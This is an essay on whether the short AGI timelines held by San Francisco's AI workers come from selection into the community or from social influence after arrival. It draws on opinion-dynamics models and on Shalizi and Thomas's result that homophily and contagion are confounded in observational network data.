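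Fellowships filter people before an AI company considers them for a permanent job. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, accepts about 4–7% of applicants and tells them that they should already be familiar with "AI risk models". For summer 2026 it made about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants, according to MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of its selection data. References from AI safety organisations, which applicants usually get by having already spent time in the community, were more strongly associated with selection than any other type of reference. Yet they added little to predictions of how mentors would later rate the fellows once the analysis took other features into account. The analysis also found that a score for applicants' "theory of change", roughly how they think their work would help, was an effective screen that took little effort. These findings are better evidence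 of a filter than a job advertisement is, because they concern who got in, but neither the references nor the score shows when applicants expect AGI.

The filter is probably stronger for some jobs than for others at the same company. Anthropic (2026) advertised a four-month fellowship with workspaces in Berkeley and London. It sought people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" for AI safety research. It emphasised software engineering for work on machine-learning systems, and an interest in economics or in AI's effects on society for economics research. In previous cohorts, between 25% and 50% of fellows received full-time offers. A fellow who accepts an offer after working in Berkeley has already spent four months talking to people there, so her timeline could reflect both selection and influence by her first day as an employee.

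Job advertisements and interview questions show what employers look for. To measure how much hiring selects for short timelines, an employer would have to ask all applicants for their timelines, hide the answers from the people making hiring decisions, and later compare the answers of those it hired with those of applicants it rejected.

### Accepting the offer

People take jobs in San Francisco for many reasons. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Zellers describes turning down every academic offer because OpenAI seemed the best place to pursue the work and San Francisco seemed an amazing city for a couple to live in. Others come for the money. Axios reports that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and a source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

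A preference for high pay or for living in the city lowers the correlation in the invented example if it is unrelated to a person's timeline. Higher salaries could then bring newcomers' forecasts closer to those of the wider field, even if San Francisco's effect on people's beliefs stayed the same. But money and belief are hard to separate completely, because shares in an AI company look more valuable to someone who expects AGI soon.

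Some people refuse to join a lab because they have short timelines. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a lab should be able to notice when its safety efforts are failing and stop building larger models until it understands more. It concludes that every major lab fails this test and that engineers who join one probably will too. A reader persuaded by this may turn down a lab's offer precisely because she expects superintelligence within a few years. She could still move to Berkeley to work for a safety organisation, which would add someone with short timelines to the Bay Area but not to the labs.

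### Staying and leaving

An employee who doubts that AGI is near may tire of a company preparing for it and leave. Imagine a company with 60 people who have short timelines and 40 who don't. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second leave each year, and the company hires nobody, about 44 and 20 will remain after three years. The share with short timelines will have risen from 60% to 68%.

First-hand accounts by disappointed sceptics are scarce. The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 reasons why i left the ai industry* comes close. Its author entered AI because AGI seemed close, and later asked whether AI would ever live up to its hype. Rapid hiring limits this filter's effect. If half of Anthropic's staff have been there for less than about nine months, most of them have had little time to become disillusioned.

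The best-known resignation of 2026 was by someone with short timelines. Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation note that AI models "will soon be superhuman systems" and that the labs are gambling with people's lives (reproduced in full in Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). He told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), so his beliefs outweighed a strong financial reason to stay. If people with short timelines also left the imaginary company at 20% a year, their share would remain at 60%.

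Most insiders who share Coxon's fears seem to stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, worried people may be more likely to stay and get promoted, but staff may also become more worried as they gain seniority and see more.

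Other departures reveal little about timelines. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Measuring how departures change a lab's average forecast would require each departing employee's timeline as well as their reason for leaving.

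### Temperament or good judgement

Selection for short timelines can favour people because of their temperament or because of their judgement of the evidence. Suppose two researchers joined AI labs in 2019. One had always expected new technologies to arrive early. The other had studied how language models improved with more data and computing power, seen no sign of a slowdown and decided that most of her colleagues were underestimating the trend. Both could have given the same timeline in a survey that year.

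AI Impacts' argument is mainly about selection on temperament, which would make experts' forecasts too early on average. Selection on judgement would also make their forecasts early, but more accurate, so how far to trust experts depends partly on which trait they were selected for. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the leaders of AI companies as "obviously selected to be bullish", but also as among the most accurate about recent progress. (80,000 Hours gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI risk, so it is part of the selection process.) Published AI researchers, a broader group, predicted in 2022 that AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. But 80,000 Hours also says that company leaders have been too optimistic in the past, which is what selection on temperament would produce.

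Both kinds of selection may also help explain differences among professional-grade forecasters. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters estimated a 25% chance of AGI by about 2047. A year later, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record and a much deeper interest in AI, estimated about a 28% chance by 2030. Samotsvety's members may have been more inclined to believe in AGI from the start, or they may have learned things through their interest in AI that the first group missed. They also made their forecast after the release of ChatGPT, which led many people to shorten their timelines.

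When an optimistic forecast comes true, we can't tell from that alone whether the forecaster weighed the evidence or expects every breakthrough to come early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. As Williams notes, a mathematician using Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If that counts as AI solving the problem, the first group did better on this question, but both kinds of optimist would have done equally well. A fair test would use many questions, including some on which progress was slower than people expected.

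### Who gets heard

Selection also affects which AI workers speak publicly about AGI. AI Impacts (2015) argued that people who expect human-level AI in ten years will be more concerned about it than people who expect it in a hundred, and so will talk about it more. Publishers also prefer alarming claims. If 30 people at a lab expected AGI in five years and each posted about it every week, while 70 expected it in fifteen years and each posted once every ten weeks, the minority would write about 81% of the posts. An outside reader could easily mistake the minority's view for the lab's.

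Long timelines can also go unrecorded because people have less reason to mention them. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and who each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 mention it. A researcher who collected predictions from the books would find five, with a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors would be about 2050. An earlier version of MIRI's collection had a similar fault. It included the inventor Ray Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass the Turing test, which measures whether a computer can be mistaken for a human in conversation, by 2029, but it omitted the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor's side of the bet.

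AI Impacts very roughly estimated that public statements gave median dates less than a decade earlier than surveys did. This bias may be weaker in San Francisco, or even reversed, because people are also more likely to state a view when they think others don't hold it, which gives sceptics a reason to speak where short timelines are common. If senior insiders sound calmer in the press than in private, as Coxon claims, the public record would also be less extreme than real opinion. But the record of who leaves is probably lopsided, because an engineer who goes home after she stops expecting AGI soon has no warning to give comparable to Coxon's announcement, which Axios reported had more than 115 million views within days.

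Surveys reduce this bias by asking everyone, but sceptics can refuse to answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which describes an expert survey from the early 2010s, quotes a conference speaker who "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether such refusals had skewed the results, the researchers pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their group. This suggests that the non-respondents were not mainly sceptics, but the other 25 still did not answer.

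## How influence after arrival can produce the same result

In the invented example, selection alone gave the movers a typical forecast of 8.8 years. Influence can produce almost the same figure even when newcomers arrive with ordinary forecasts. They might average their views with their colleagues', defer to a few respected forecasters, copy the choices of people who came before them, or yield to social pressure.

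### Averaging with colleagues

The statistician Morris DeGroot introduced the simplest model of this process in 1974. In each period, each person replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own opinion and those of her neighbours, meaning the people she pays attention to. The weights never change (Wolitzky 2022, *The DeGroot Learning Model*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newcomer expects AGI in 20 years and joins a team whose members all expect it in 6. Each month her forecast moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards theirs. It falls to 18.6 years after one month and 17.3 after two. After *t* months it is 6 + 14 × 0.9^*t*. After 15 months it is about 8.9 years, almost exactly the figure that selection produced.

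The calculation holds the colleagues' forecast fixed and ignores elapsed time. If everyone thought in calendar dates, each date would come 1.25 years closer over the 15 months, and her forecast would be about 7.6 years. The result also depends on how much her colleagues' forecast influences hers, which nobody seems to have measured. The table gives her forecast for other invented values.

| Share of the remaining gap she closes each month | After 6 months | After 15 months | After 36 months |
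|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.3 years | 12.5 years | 8.2 years |
| 10% | 13.4 years | 8.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 20% | 9.7 years | 6.5 years | 6.0 years |

Averaging also narrows disagreement. A second newcomer who at first expects AGI in 40 years, and closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month, would expect it in 13 years after 15 months. The two newcomers' forecasts would then be about 4 years apart, down from 20. Selection on a general inclination to move hardly reduces the proportional spread of forecasts, so close agreement among people who have spent years in San Francisco would favour influence as the explanation, unless those who disagreed had left.

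The newcomer also influences her colleagues. If the team moves a hundredth of the way towards her each month while she moves a tenth of the way towards them, everyone ends up expecting AGI in about 7.3 years, more than a year later than the team first expected. This influence matters at a company that hires quickly. If 100 people who expect AGI in 6 years hired another 100 who expect it in 20, and everyone listened equally to everyone else, they would settle on 13 years. Because so many of Anthropic's staff arrived recently, averaging inside the company could explain their short timelines only if newcomers listen to veterans far more than the reverse.

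### Where the short timelines come from

When people average their forecasts, the result falls between the highest and lowest of them. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain that repeated averaging therefore narrows the gap between the group's highest and lowest beliefs. If everyone is linked to everyone else, at least indirectly, and beliefs do not oscillate, the group converges on a weighted average of its initial beliefs. Averaging can spread a view and concentrate it in one city, but it cannot create a view more extreme than those already present. For example, a team whose forecasts range from 6 to 40 years cannot reach a forecast of 5 years by averaging.

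The group's average can still move a long way. *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization* (Turner and Smaldino, 2020) proposes that people with extreme opinions may be harder to persuade than moderates. Suppose three housemates expect AGI in 4, 10 and 16 years, and the one who says 4 never changes their estimate while the other two keep moving theirs toward the group average. All three end up at 4. The house average has dropped by six years, to an estimate that one housemate held from the start.

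An explanation based on averaging therefore needs founders who already expected AGI soon, and selection is an obvious way to get them. Without such founders, something else has to push forecasts beyond their initial range. New evidence could do this, as could several habits of people who talk mostly to one another.

### Deferring to the same few people

Building a forecast of AGI from scratch takes a lot of work, and many people borrow one. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of those who quote a timeline have formed an independent view. If so, people may be treating one another's forecasts as separate evidence when they all come from the same ten or so forecasters. Clarke worried that this would make people overconfident, and that groups who talked to each other most would converge on similar timelines without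 good reason.

In an invented example, a newcomer gives AGI by 2032 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and assumes that each independent believer she meets should double the odds. After meeting five, she reaches odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. But if all five took their view from the same podcast, she has counted the same evidence five times and should have doubled the odds only once, to reach 33%. If each of the five was only 60% sure, she is now more confident than any of them, which could not happen if she had averaged their estimates with her own. When she repeats her 89% at the next party, they may raise their estimates too.

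Economists use the term persuasion bias for the failure to account for possible repetition in the information one receives. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, show that this error makes a person's influence depend on her connections as well as her accuracy. Laboratory work suggests that the error is common. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when the apparent agreement was false as when it came from independent primary sources. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular opinion not always so popular*, Stephen Garcia and Norbert Schwarz found that one opinion, repeated often enough, has nearly as much influence as the same opinion from several people. Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, found that influence in a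 network depended on listening to many others as well as on having many listeners. A host who collects everyone's forecasts and passes them on might therefore shape a community's timelines without being a good forecaster.

Deference does not always mislead. Golub and Jackson consider large groups whose members start with noisy beliefs that are right on average. Such a group converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the group grows. A handful of forecasters who get some attention from everybody, even indirectly, can keep that influence from shrinking to zero. The resulting error could be in either direction, since a community that deferred to overly cautious forecasters would expect AGI too late.

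A commenter on Clarke's post described a chain of deference from 2018. More than a dozen people told the commenter that AI was about to reach some threshold, because smart people they trusted had said so. A couple of those people had heard it from other smart people, who got it from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hassabis was proved right about a year later, but the dozen or more predictions still reflected roughly one person's judgement. The commenter lives outside the Bay Area, and deference would create a gap between cities only if people in San Francisco deferred more than people elsewhere, or deferred to forecasters with shorter timelines.

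People can also move their forecasts away from those of someone they distrust. Another commenter pointed out that if the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says current systems cannot lead to AGI, and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, people there may react by expecting AGI even sooner. To use invented numbers, if someone expects AGI in 8 years and a critic says 50, moving away from the critic by a tenth of the gap gives 3.8 years, which is below both starting forecasts. Sunstein (2009) describes a similar danger in groups that cut themselves off, where once members can discredit what outsiders say, nothing stops the group from drifting towards an extreme.

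### Copying choices

In an information cascade, people copy others' earlier choices because those choices seem to be stronger evidence than their own information. Golub and Jackson cite 1992 models of this herding by Abhijit Banerjee and by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Suppose engineers decide one after another whether to quit a good job and work on AI safety, which each thinks worthwhile only if AGI is near. Every engineer begins undecided, studies the question alone and gets the right answer 70% of the time. She can see what earlier engineers did but not why, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own study. If the first two quit, the third should quit as well, even if she concluded from her own study that AGI was far off, because two judgements outweigh one. Every later engineer is then in the same position as the third. If the first two choose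 differently, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. Under these assumptions, the engineers settle on the wrong choice about 16% of the time, whereas a majority of 100 independent engineers would almost never be wrong.

Each engineer in the line is right to copy, given what she can see. But even the hundredth engineer's choice depends on only two people's private study, so one strong piece of public news could reverse everyone's choice. If short timelines in San Francisco came mainly from a cascade, they should be easy to overturn.

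When someone names a year for AGI and explains why, others learn much more than they would from that person's decision to quit, so cascades should be weaker where people explain their views. Even so, people in the Bay Area can learn a good deal from what others do. At The Curve, a friend at a major lab told Pariser that the labs all had a plan for controlling AI over the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan for after that. A visitor could infer a short timeline from that planning horizon without hearing any argument for it.

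### Saying what the group wants to hear

Social pressure on what some people say can change what others sincerely believe. Sunstein (2000), in the *Yale Law Journal*, quotes the observation that as a group polarises, its members grow reluctant to mention information that might contradict the emerging consensus. A newcomer who averages what she hears then misses any contrary information that others kept to themselves.

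Suppose four colleagues privately expect AGI in 8, 10, 12 and 14 years, but at lunch each gives a number a quarter shorter to avoid seeming complacent. A newcomer hears 6, 7.5, 9 and 10.5 years, the first of which is shorter than any of them believes. If she adopts the average, she will sincerely expect AGI in about 8 years, while her colleagues' real average is 11. People could also give longer forecasts than they believe, as Coxon says they do in public.

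Pressure may also steer what a person thinks about. Andy Matuschak, who researches learning, complains in *San Francisco tech culture makes research hard* that conversation in the city rarely helps him and often distorts his sense of what he is looking for. He writes that people there celebrate shipping products, growth, huge sums of money and going viral, while his achievement for a month might be to understand one new detail. He is writing about research rather than AGI timelines. He evidently noticed the pressure, but someone who had absorbed the local priorities more fully might not have.

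### Does talk among like-minded people push them further?

Group polarisation is the best-studied process that could make a group's views more extreme than they were at the start. *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (2017) describes the usual test. People who are all on the same side of a neutral point talk to each other, and the group has polarised if its average is further from that point afterwards. Researchers first noticed the effect when small groups chose riskier options after a discussion, and hundreds of experiments have since found comparable shifts, including some towards caution.

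*Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) gives two common explanations for why like-minded groups polarise. People who lean the same way mostly give one another new arguments for that side, and a group may also see one end of the opinion scale as more admirable. In a Berkeley group house, each resident might know a different reason to expect AGI soon, and by the end of dinner everyone would know all of them. The residents could also admire people who take alarming possibilities seriously. The paper notes that both explanations have a problem, because they predict polarisation in every like-minded group.

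Recent experiments do find polarisation in political discussions. For *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers* (2023), Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley recruited 724 supporters of Britain's two main parties and randomly assigned most of them to discuss asylum policy on Zoom, either with their own side or in a mixed group. After 30 minutes, the gap between the two parties' supporters was more than one point wider on a 0-to-10 scale among people from like-minded groups than among people from mixed ones. Part of that difference could have come from mixed groups drawing their members closer together.

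For *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues ran 391 three-person discussions of US policy. In groups with nobody on the opposing side, the average extremity of members' views rose from 2.08 to 2.39 on a scale from 0 to 3. In groups with both sides present, it barely moved, from 1.92 to 1.96. But the researchers made this comparison after the fact and had not randomly assigned people to one-sided groups. Those groups arose because too few participants held the minority view on two of the three topics.

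Turner (2021), in *Four studies of communicative, cognitive, and social factors in extremism and polarization*, argues that simple conformity may account for most published findings of group polarisation. For example, if the highest answer on a questionnaire is 3, three people with true opinions of 1, 2 and 6 can only answer 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 2. If they then talk and compromise on their true average of 3, they all answer 3. The recorded average has risen by a point, although the true average has not changed. The scales in both recent experiments also have upper limits. A study of timelines could largely avoid the problem by letting people name any year.

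The setting of a discussion also affects whether it polarises people. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (*Deliberative Distortions?*) examined 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue from 21 Deliberative Polls, events designed to make people weigh competing arguments. They found no routine or strong polarisation and, if anything, slight moderation. Those groups were not selected to be like-minded, but Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (*Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*, 2015) found that people with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even when they deliberated only with one another. In a laboratory game, Jachimowicz and Puppe (*Deliberation in group decisions*) also found that discussion moderated people's preferences. Hobolt and colleagues suspect that the rules of deliberative events, which call for openness and balanced information, may explain why they reduce polarisation.

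On this evidence, polarisation is a plausible result of loose conversation among people who already agree, but much less likely when something exposes them to opposing views. It is hard to say which describes San Francisco's AI scene better. The rationalist ideal of clear reasoning should encourage people to look for counterarguments, but a house full of people who expect AGI by 2030 may contain nobody who can argue for 2060 with conviction. The experiments also concern political attitudes and choices in a game, whereas an AGI timeline has no obvious neutral point and will eventually prove right or wrong. Any shift after half an hour with strangers may fade within days, while housemates have years to reinforce one another's views.

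### What people say changed their minds

A blogger who writes as Raemon described how his timeline had shortened in a 2018 post, *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*. In 2016 he had thought AGI might be anywhere from 25 to 100 years away. Two years later, ten years seemed plausible to him, twenty "quite possible" and thirty "quite likely". Much of the post passes on the views of Andrew Critch, founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, who advised people with enough savings to live comfortably for three years to quit their jobs and study AI full-time.

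Raemon admitted that a "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of his new numbers came from what smart people he respected seemed to think, and he saw a decent chance that those people were in a "runaway information cascade". The seven essays or bodies of work he listed behind his view came from only four writers. He gave little weight to AI researchers who said AGI was decades away, because their answers changed with the wording of the question. Critch would often tell him something that sounded ridiculous, they would argue for an hour or two, and Raemon would come to agree. This happened so often that Raemon learned to give Critch the benefit of the doubt. DeGroot's model leaves out this gradual shift from argument to deference, because the weights people give each other's opinions never change in it.

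But Raemon also had evidence. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go, struck him as a concrete sign that progress could be faster and simpler than expected, and companies were developing chips especially for AI. He had also considered the other side, and found Sarah Constantin's argument that AI still lacked a key piece of general intelligence the strongest he had seen against imminent AGI. Anyone in Toronto could have read about AlphaGo Zero and read most of the essays on his list. Raemon says when he changed his mind but does not link the change to a move, so his account is better evidence that respected friends can shorten someone's timeline than that being in Berkeley shortened his.

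Influence can also lengthen timelines, so counting only conversions to short timelines would miss part of its effect. One commenter on Clarke's post reported moving towards slower timelines because of the forecaster Matthew Barnett, and towards faster ones after noticing possible quick improvements in AI and hearing several people say that it was coming soon. In a note on *Broad timelines*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, a forecaster says that taking other people's views into account makes their median later but raises their probability of very short timelines.

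Published accounts from people who moved to San Francisco and kept their old forecast are harder to find, perhaps because people are less likely to write about a view that didn't change. Neither Karpathy nor Lambert gives forecasts from both before and after a move, and The Algorithmic Bridge describes its disillusioned author leaving an industry, not a city. Accounts from people who left the Bay Area and then lengthened their timelines would be especially useful, because a belief that fades once its holder stops hearing it from others probably depended more on those people than on the evidence. Even then, some people might have left because they already had doubts.

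People can honestly report why they expect AGI soon and still be wrong about what persuaded them. One of Clarke's commenters warned that when somebody gives technical reasons for expecting AGI in a certain number of years, listeners may think the reasons persuaded them when they actually deferred to the speaker. Those reasons may also be one-sided, since a person who expects AGI soon may not know or mention the best counterarguments. An engineer who says that a graph convinced her may be reporting her thoughts accurately, yet the same graph might not have convinced her if it had come from a stranger. The forecaster on the *Broad timelines* page similarly finds it hard to separate deference from independent views, because the views that feel independent grew out of conversations with a wide range of people.

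Pride also distorts written accounts. If Raemon found his reliance on other people embarrassing, less frank writers may leave theirs out, so these accounts probably overstate the influence of evidence relative to that of friends. Someone who now expects AGI in 2029 may also not remember exactly what she expected in 2023, and she cannot know what she would forecast today if she had stayed in Toronto.

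## Why data on who knows whom cannot separate the two

The two invented examples both ended with a forecast of about nine years, although one relied on selection alone and the other on averaging with colleagues. A researcher who knew who talks to whom in San Francisco could check whether people move towards their friends' forecasts. However, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that this check generally cannot separate selection from influence when friends are alike in an unmeasured trait (latent homophily).

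"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" begins with a question that parents ask, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey's example inspires him. He might also jump because the two met through a shared love of roller coasters, and both are thrill-seekers who are likely to jump anyway. Or they might both be on a bridge that is falling down. The falling bridge corresponds to shared evidence, such as an unreleased model that two colleagues both use. Holding Joey back would keep Ian from jumping only in the first case, but an observer who sees two friends jump can't tell which case it is.

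### The trait, the tie and the two timelines

For an engineer *i* and her friend *j*, the argument needs four kinds of variable:

- *X*ᵢ and *X*ⱼ are their levels of technological optimism, which nobody has measured.
- *Z*ᵢ and *Z*ⱼ are traits that the researcher has measured, such as age and employer.
- *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the engineer considers *j* a friend, and 0 otherwise.
- *Y*ᵢ(*t*) and *Y*ⱼ(*t*) are their timelines in year *t*.

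Optimism affects both who becomes friends with whom and what timelines people hold. Each person's timeline also depends partly on their timeline the year before. The researcher wants to know whether the friend's timeline last year, *Y*ⱼ(*t* − 1), affects the engineer's timeline this year, *Y*ᵢ(*t*).

The engineer's forecast in 2026 would be linked to her friend's forecast in 2025 even if the friend's had no effect on hers. A friend who had a short timeline in 2025 is probably an optimist. Since optimists tend to befriend one another, the engineer is probably an optimist too, and so is more likely to have a short timeline in 2026. Statisticians call this kind of indirect link a back-door path. Because of it, a researcher can predict the engineer's forecast from her friend's even though neither has persuaded the other.

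Comparing only engineers who had the same forecast last year doesn't separate selection from influence, because optimism continues to affect how people react to news. Two engineers might both have said 2045 in 2025, but the more optimistic one will read more into the next model release. When people choose friends who share their optimism, her friend's forecast helps predict her reaction even if the friend has no influence on her.

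An invented example shows how large such an effect could be. Of 1,000 engineers, half are optimists and half are sceptics. Each has one friend, who has an 80% chance of being the same type. In 2025, 60% of the optimists and 20% of the sceptics have short timelines, which leaves 600 engineers with long ones. Of those 600, half of the optimists and a tenth of the sceptics switch to short timelines over the next year, solely because of news they read.

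| Engineers with long timelines in 2025 | Friend had a short timeline | Friend had a long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Number of engineers | 216 | 384 |
| Optimists among them | 104 (48%) | 96 (25%) |
| Switched to a short timeline by 2026 | 63 (29%) | 77 (20%) |

All 600 engineers started with long timelines and none were influenced by their friends, yet those whose friends had short timelines were almost one and a half times as likely to switch. If the researcher knew who was an optimist and compared engineers within each group, the difference would disappear, because half of the optimists and a tenth of the sceptics switched regardless of what their friends thought.

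A larger survey would not help, because engineers with identical temperaments could produce the same two rates if a friend's short timeline raised their chance of switching from 20% to 29%. Shalizi and Thomas show that the problem remains even if the researcher controls for measured traits, adds a third friend to the analysis, allows traits to change over time or assumes that all relationships are linear. Clark (2026) adds in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* that giving each person a separate baseline does not solve it.

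### One-sided friendships

Some researchers have looked for influence in friendships that only one person reports. If Irene names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Irene, his behaviour should influence hers more than hers influences his. A shared outside cause, such as a new fast-food restaurant, should affect both of them equally. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used this reasoning in 2007 to argue that obesity spreads between friends. The same test could be used in San Francisco to check whether newcomers adopt the views of the well-known forecasters they name as friends more than the forecasters adopt theirs.

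Shalizi and Thomas tested the idea by simulating 400 people who had no influence on one another. Each had a hidden trait between 0 and 1, and people with similar traits were more likely to know each other. Each person named one acquaintance as a friend, favoring those with traits near the middle of the range. Everyone's outcome initially depended on their own trait, then rose twice, with larger increases for people with higher trait values. For AI workers, the outcome could be how strongly someone expects AGI soon, which would rise fastest among the most optimistic.

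Shalizi and Thomas then estimated how well a named friend's earlier outcomes predicted the latest outcome of the person who named them, and the reverse, controlling for each person's own previous outcome. They did this 5,000 times with newly generated people and friendships. Since there was no influence, with an unbiased method the named friend would have been the better predictor in about half of the runs. The named friend came out as the better predictor in about 77% of them, so the estimates leaned towards the pattern researchers had taken as a sign of influence. This does not mean that 77% of such studies would report a statistically significant result. Controlling for more of each person's past reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

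The false pattern arises only when the people named as friends differ systematically in the hidden trait from those who name them, and the relationship between the trait and the outcome varies across the trait's range. Both conditions are plausible in San Francisco. Newcomers may name party hosts and senior researchers who are unusually optimistic about AI, and a little extra optimism may change a sceptic's forecast much more than a believer's.

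### When copying looks like temperament

Researchers can also mistake influence for the effect of a trait. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave each person one of two fixed social types and made friendships more common between people of the same type. A coin flip decided which of two opinions each person started with, so opinion initially had nothing to do with type. At each step a randomly chosen person picked a random friend and almost always copied that friend's opinion. After 3,000 steps, each opinion had become associated with one of the types.

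In one run, the association between type and opinion was statistically significant in one direction and later in the other. In a network without homophily, the deviations were much smaller. Shalizi (2010) explains in *Return of "Homophily, Contagion, Confounding"* that the separation recurs reliably, but which opinion goes with which type is random.

The types could be engineers who grew up reading science fiction and engineers who came from chip design. If each group mostly talked among themselves, the science-fiction readers might all come to expect AGI soon while the chip designers did not. A survey would then show that reading science fiction predicts short timelines, and an analyst might conclude that people already inclined to expect AGI soon had moved to San Francisco. But reading science fiction would have affected forecasts only by influencing who talked to whom.

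This makes it harder to measure the correlation in the selection example, between short timelines and an inclination to join San Francisco's AI industry. Among people who already know one another, copying could have produced some or all of that correlation. A researcher would do better to measure both traits before people join the community, including its online forums. Shalizi and Thomas also recommend building a neutral model, which includes every relevant process except the one being tested, and checking whether it can reproduce the data.

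### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty, the reflection problem, in 1993. As Shalizi and Thomas summarise it, he asked whether data can show how much a person's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of her group. He found that data generally cannot show this without strong assumptions about the form of the relationship, and perhaps not even then.

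A simple linear model shows how this could happen in an AI lab. Let *y* be an engineer's forecast in years and *x* the hours a week she spends with unreleased models. Let *ȳ* and *x̄* be her team's averages, and suppose that

*y* = *a* + *bȳ* + *cx* + *dx̄*

Here *b* is the influence of her colleagues' forecasts, and *d* is the effect of being on a team that uses the models heavily, perhaps because colleagues show her what the models can do. Averaging the equation over the whole team gives *ȳ* = (*a* + (*c* + *d*)*x̄*)/(1 − *b*). The team's average forecast therefore depends only on its average hours. Substituting this back into the original equation gives

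*y* = *a*/(1 − *b*) + *cx* + [(*bc* + *d*)/(1 − *b*)]*x̄*

The data determine *c* and the whole coefficient on *x̄*, but not *b* and *d* separately. Suppose both measurable coefficients are −0.5. Colleagues' forecasts might then have a weight of one half, with *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0. They might equally have no weight, with *b* = 0 and *d* = −0.5, in which case the team's experience with the models would account for everything the first interpretation attributes to persuasion.

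The reflection problem arises because each engineer's forecast both depends on the team's average and helps determine it, so randomly assigning engineers to teams would not remove it. Latent homophily arises because people choose their friends. It would remain even if a researcher had an exact record of what each friend said the year before and used that instead of group averages.

### Measuring the trait

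The most direct repair is to measure the hidden trait. According to Shalizi and Thomas, it is enough to measure either everything about the trait that affects friendships or everything about it that affects the outcome. A study of AI workers could therefore concentrate on why each tie formed. This is fairly credible for assigned colleagues, because when a manager puts two engineers on a project, company records may show the reasons, such as their skills and start dates. It is much less credible for chosen friends. If two people decide to share a house after talking about AGI all night at a party, the reason may be the optimism that the researcher failed to measure.

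Controlling for how optimistic people say they are can also remove some of the influence that the researcher is trying to find. If an engineer is asked after a year in San Francisco, her colleagues may have changed her optimism as well as her forecast.

The method in *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data* (Liu 2026) also assumes that the researcher has observed the characteristics that drive both ties and outcomes. Liu applied it to 3,018 residents of 16 Ugandan villages, some of whom had adopted a service for texting local officials. Village leaders had nearly twice as many ties as other residents, so people with several friends who used the service were not typical villagers. The method models how ties form and averages over the networks that could have existed. It can therefore estimate how having two friends who used the service would affect the whole population,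 including people with only one tie.

The method could estimate what a typical newcomer to AI work would forecast if she had two friends with short timelines. But the estimate would be wrong if unmeasured optimism had influenced both her choice of friends and her forecast. Liu acknowledges that assuming no such unmeasured influence is a strong assumption for social ties.

Another approach estimates how much similarity homophily produces by itself. Shalizi and Thomas mention a study by Felix Elwert and Christakis that used a third person who should be as similar to the subject as the friend is but have no influence. In a Berkeley group house, that person could be someone who agreed to move in and then had to cancel. If the residents' later forecasts are as close to hers as to those of the person who did move in, living together probably had little effect. The comparison assumes that the cancellation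 had nothing to do with her views on AI and that she didn't stay in close touch with the residents.

### Matching people on what is known about them

Matching compares people who look alike in the data but differ in whether they have friends who hold a belief or use a product. *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) used matching to study how a mobile service, Yahoo! Go, spread among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger for about five months after its launch in 2007. The data had 46 variables for each user, including demographics, devices, messages and the kinds of web page they viewed.

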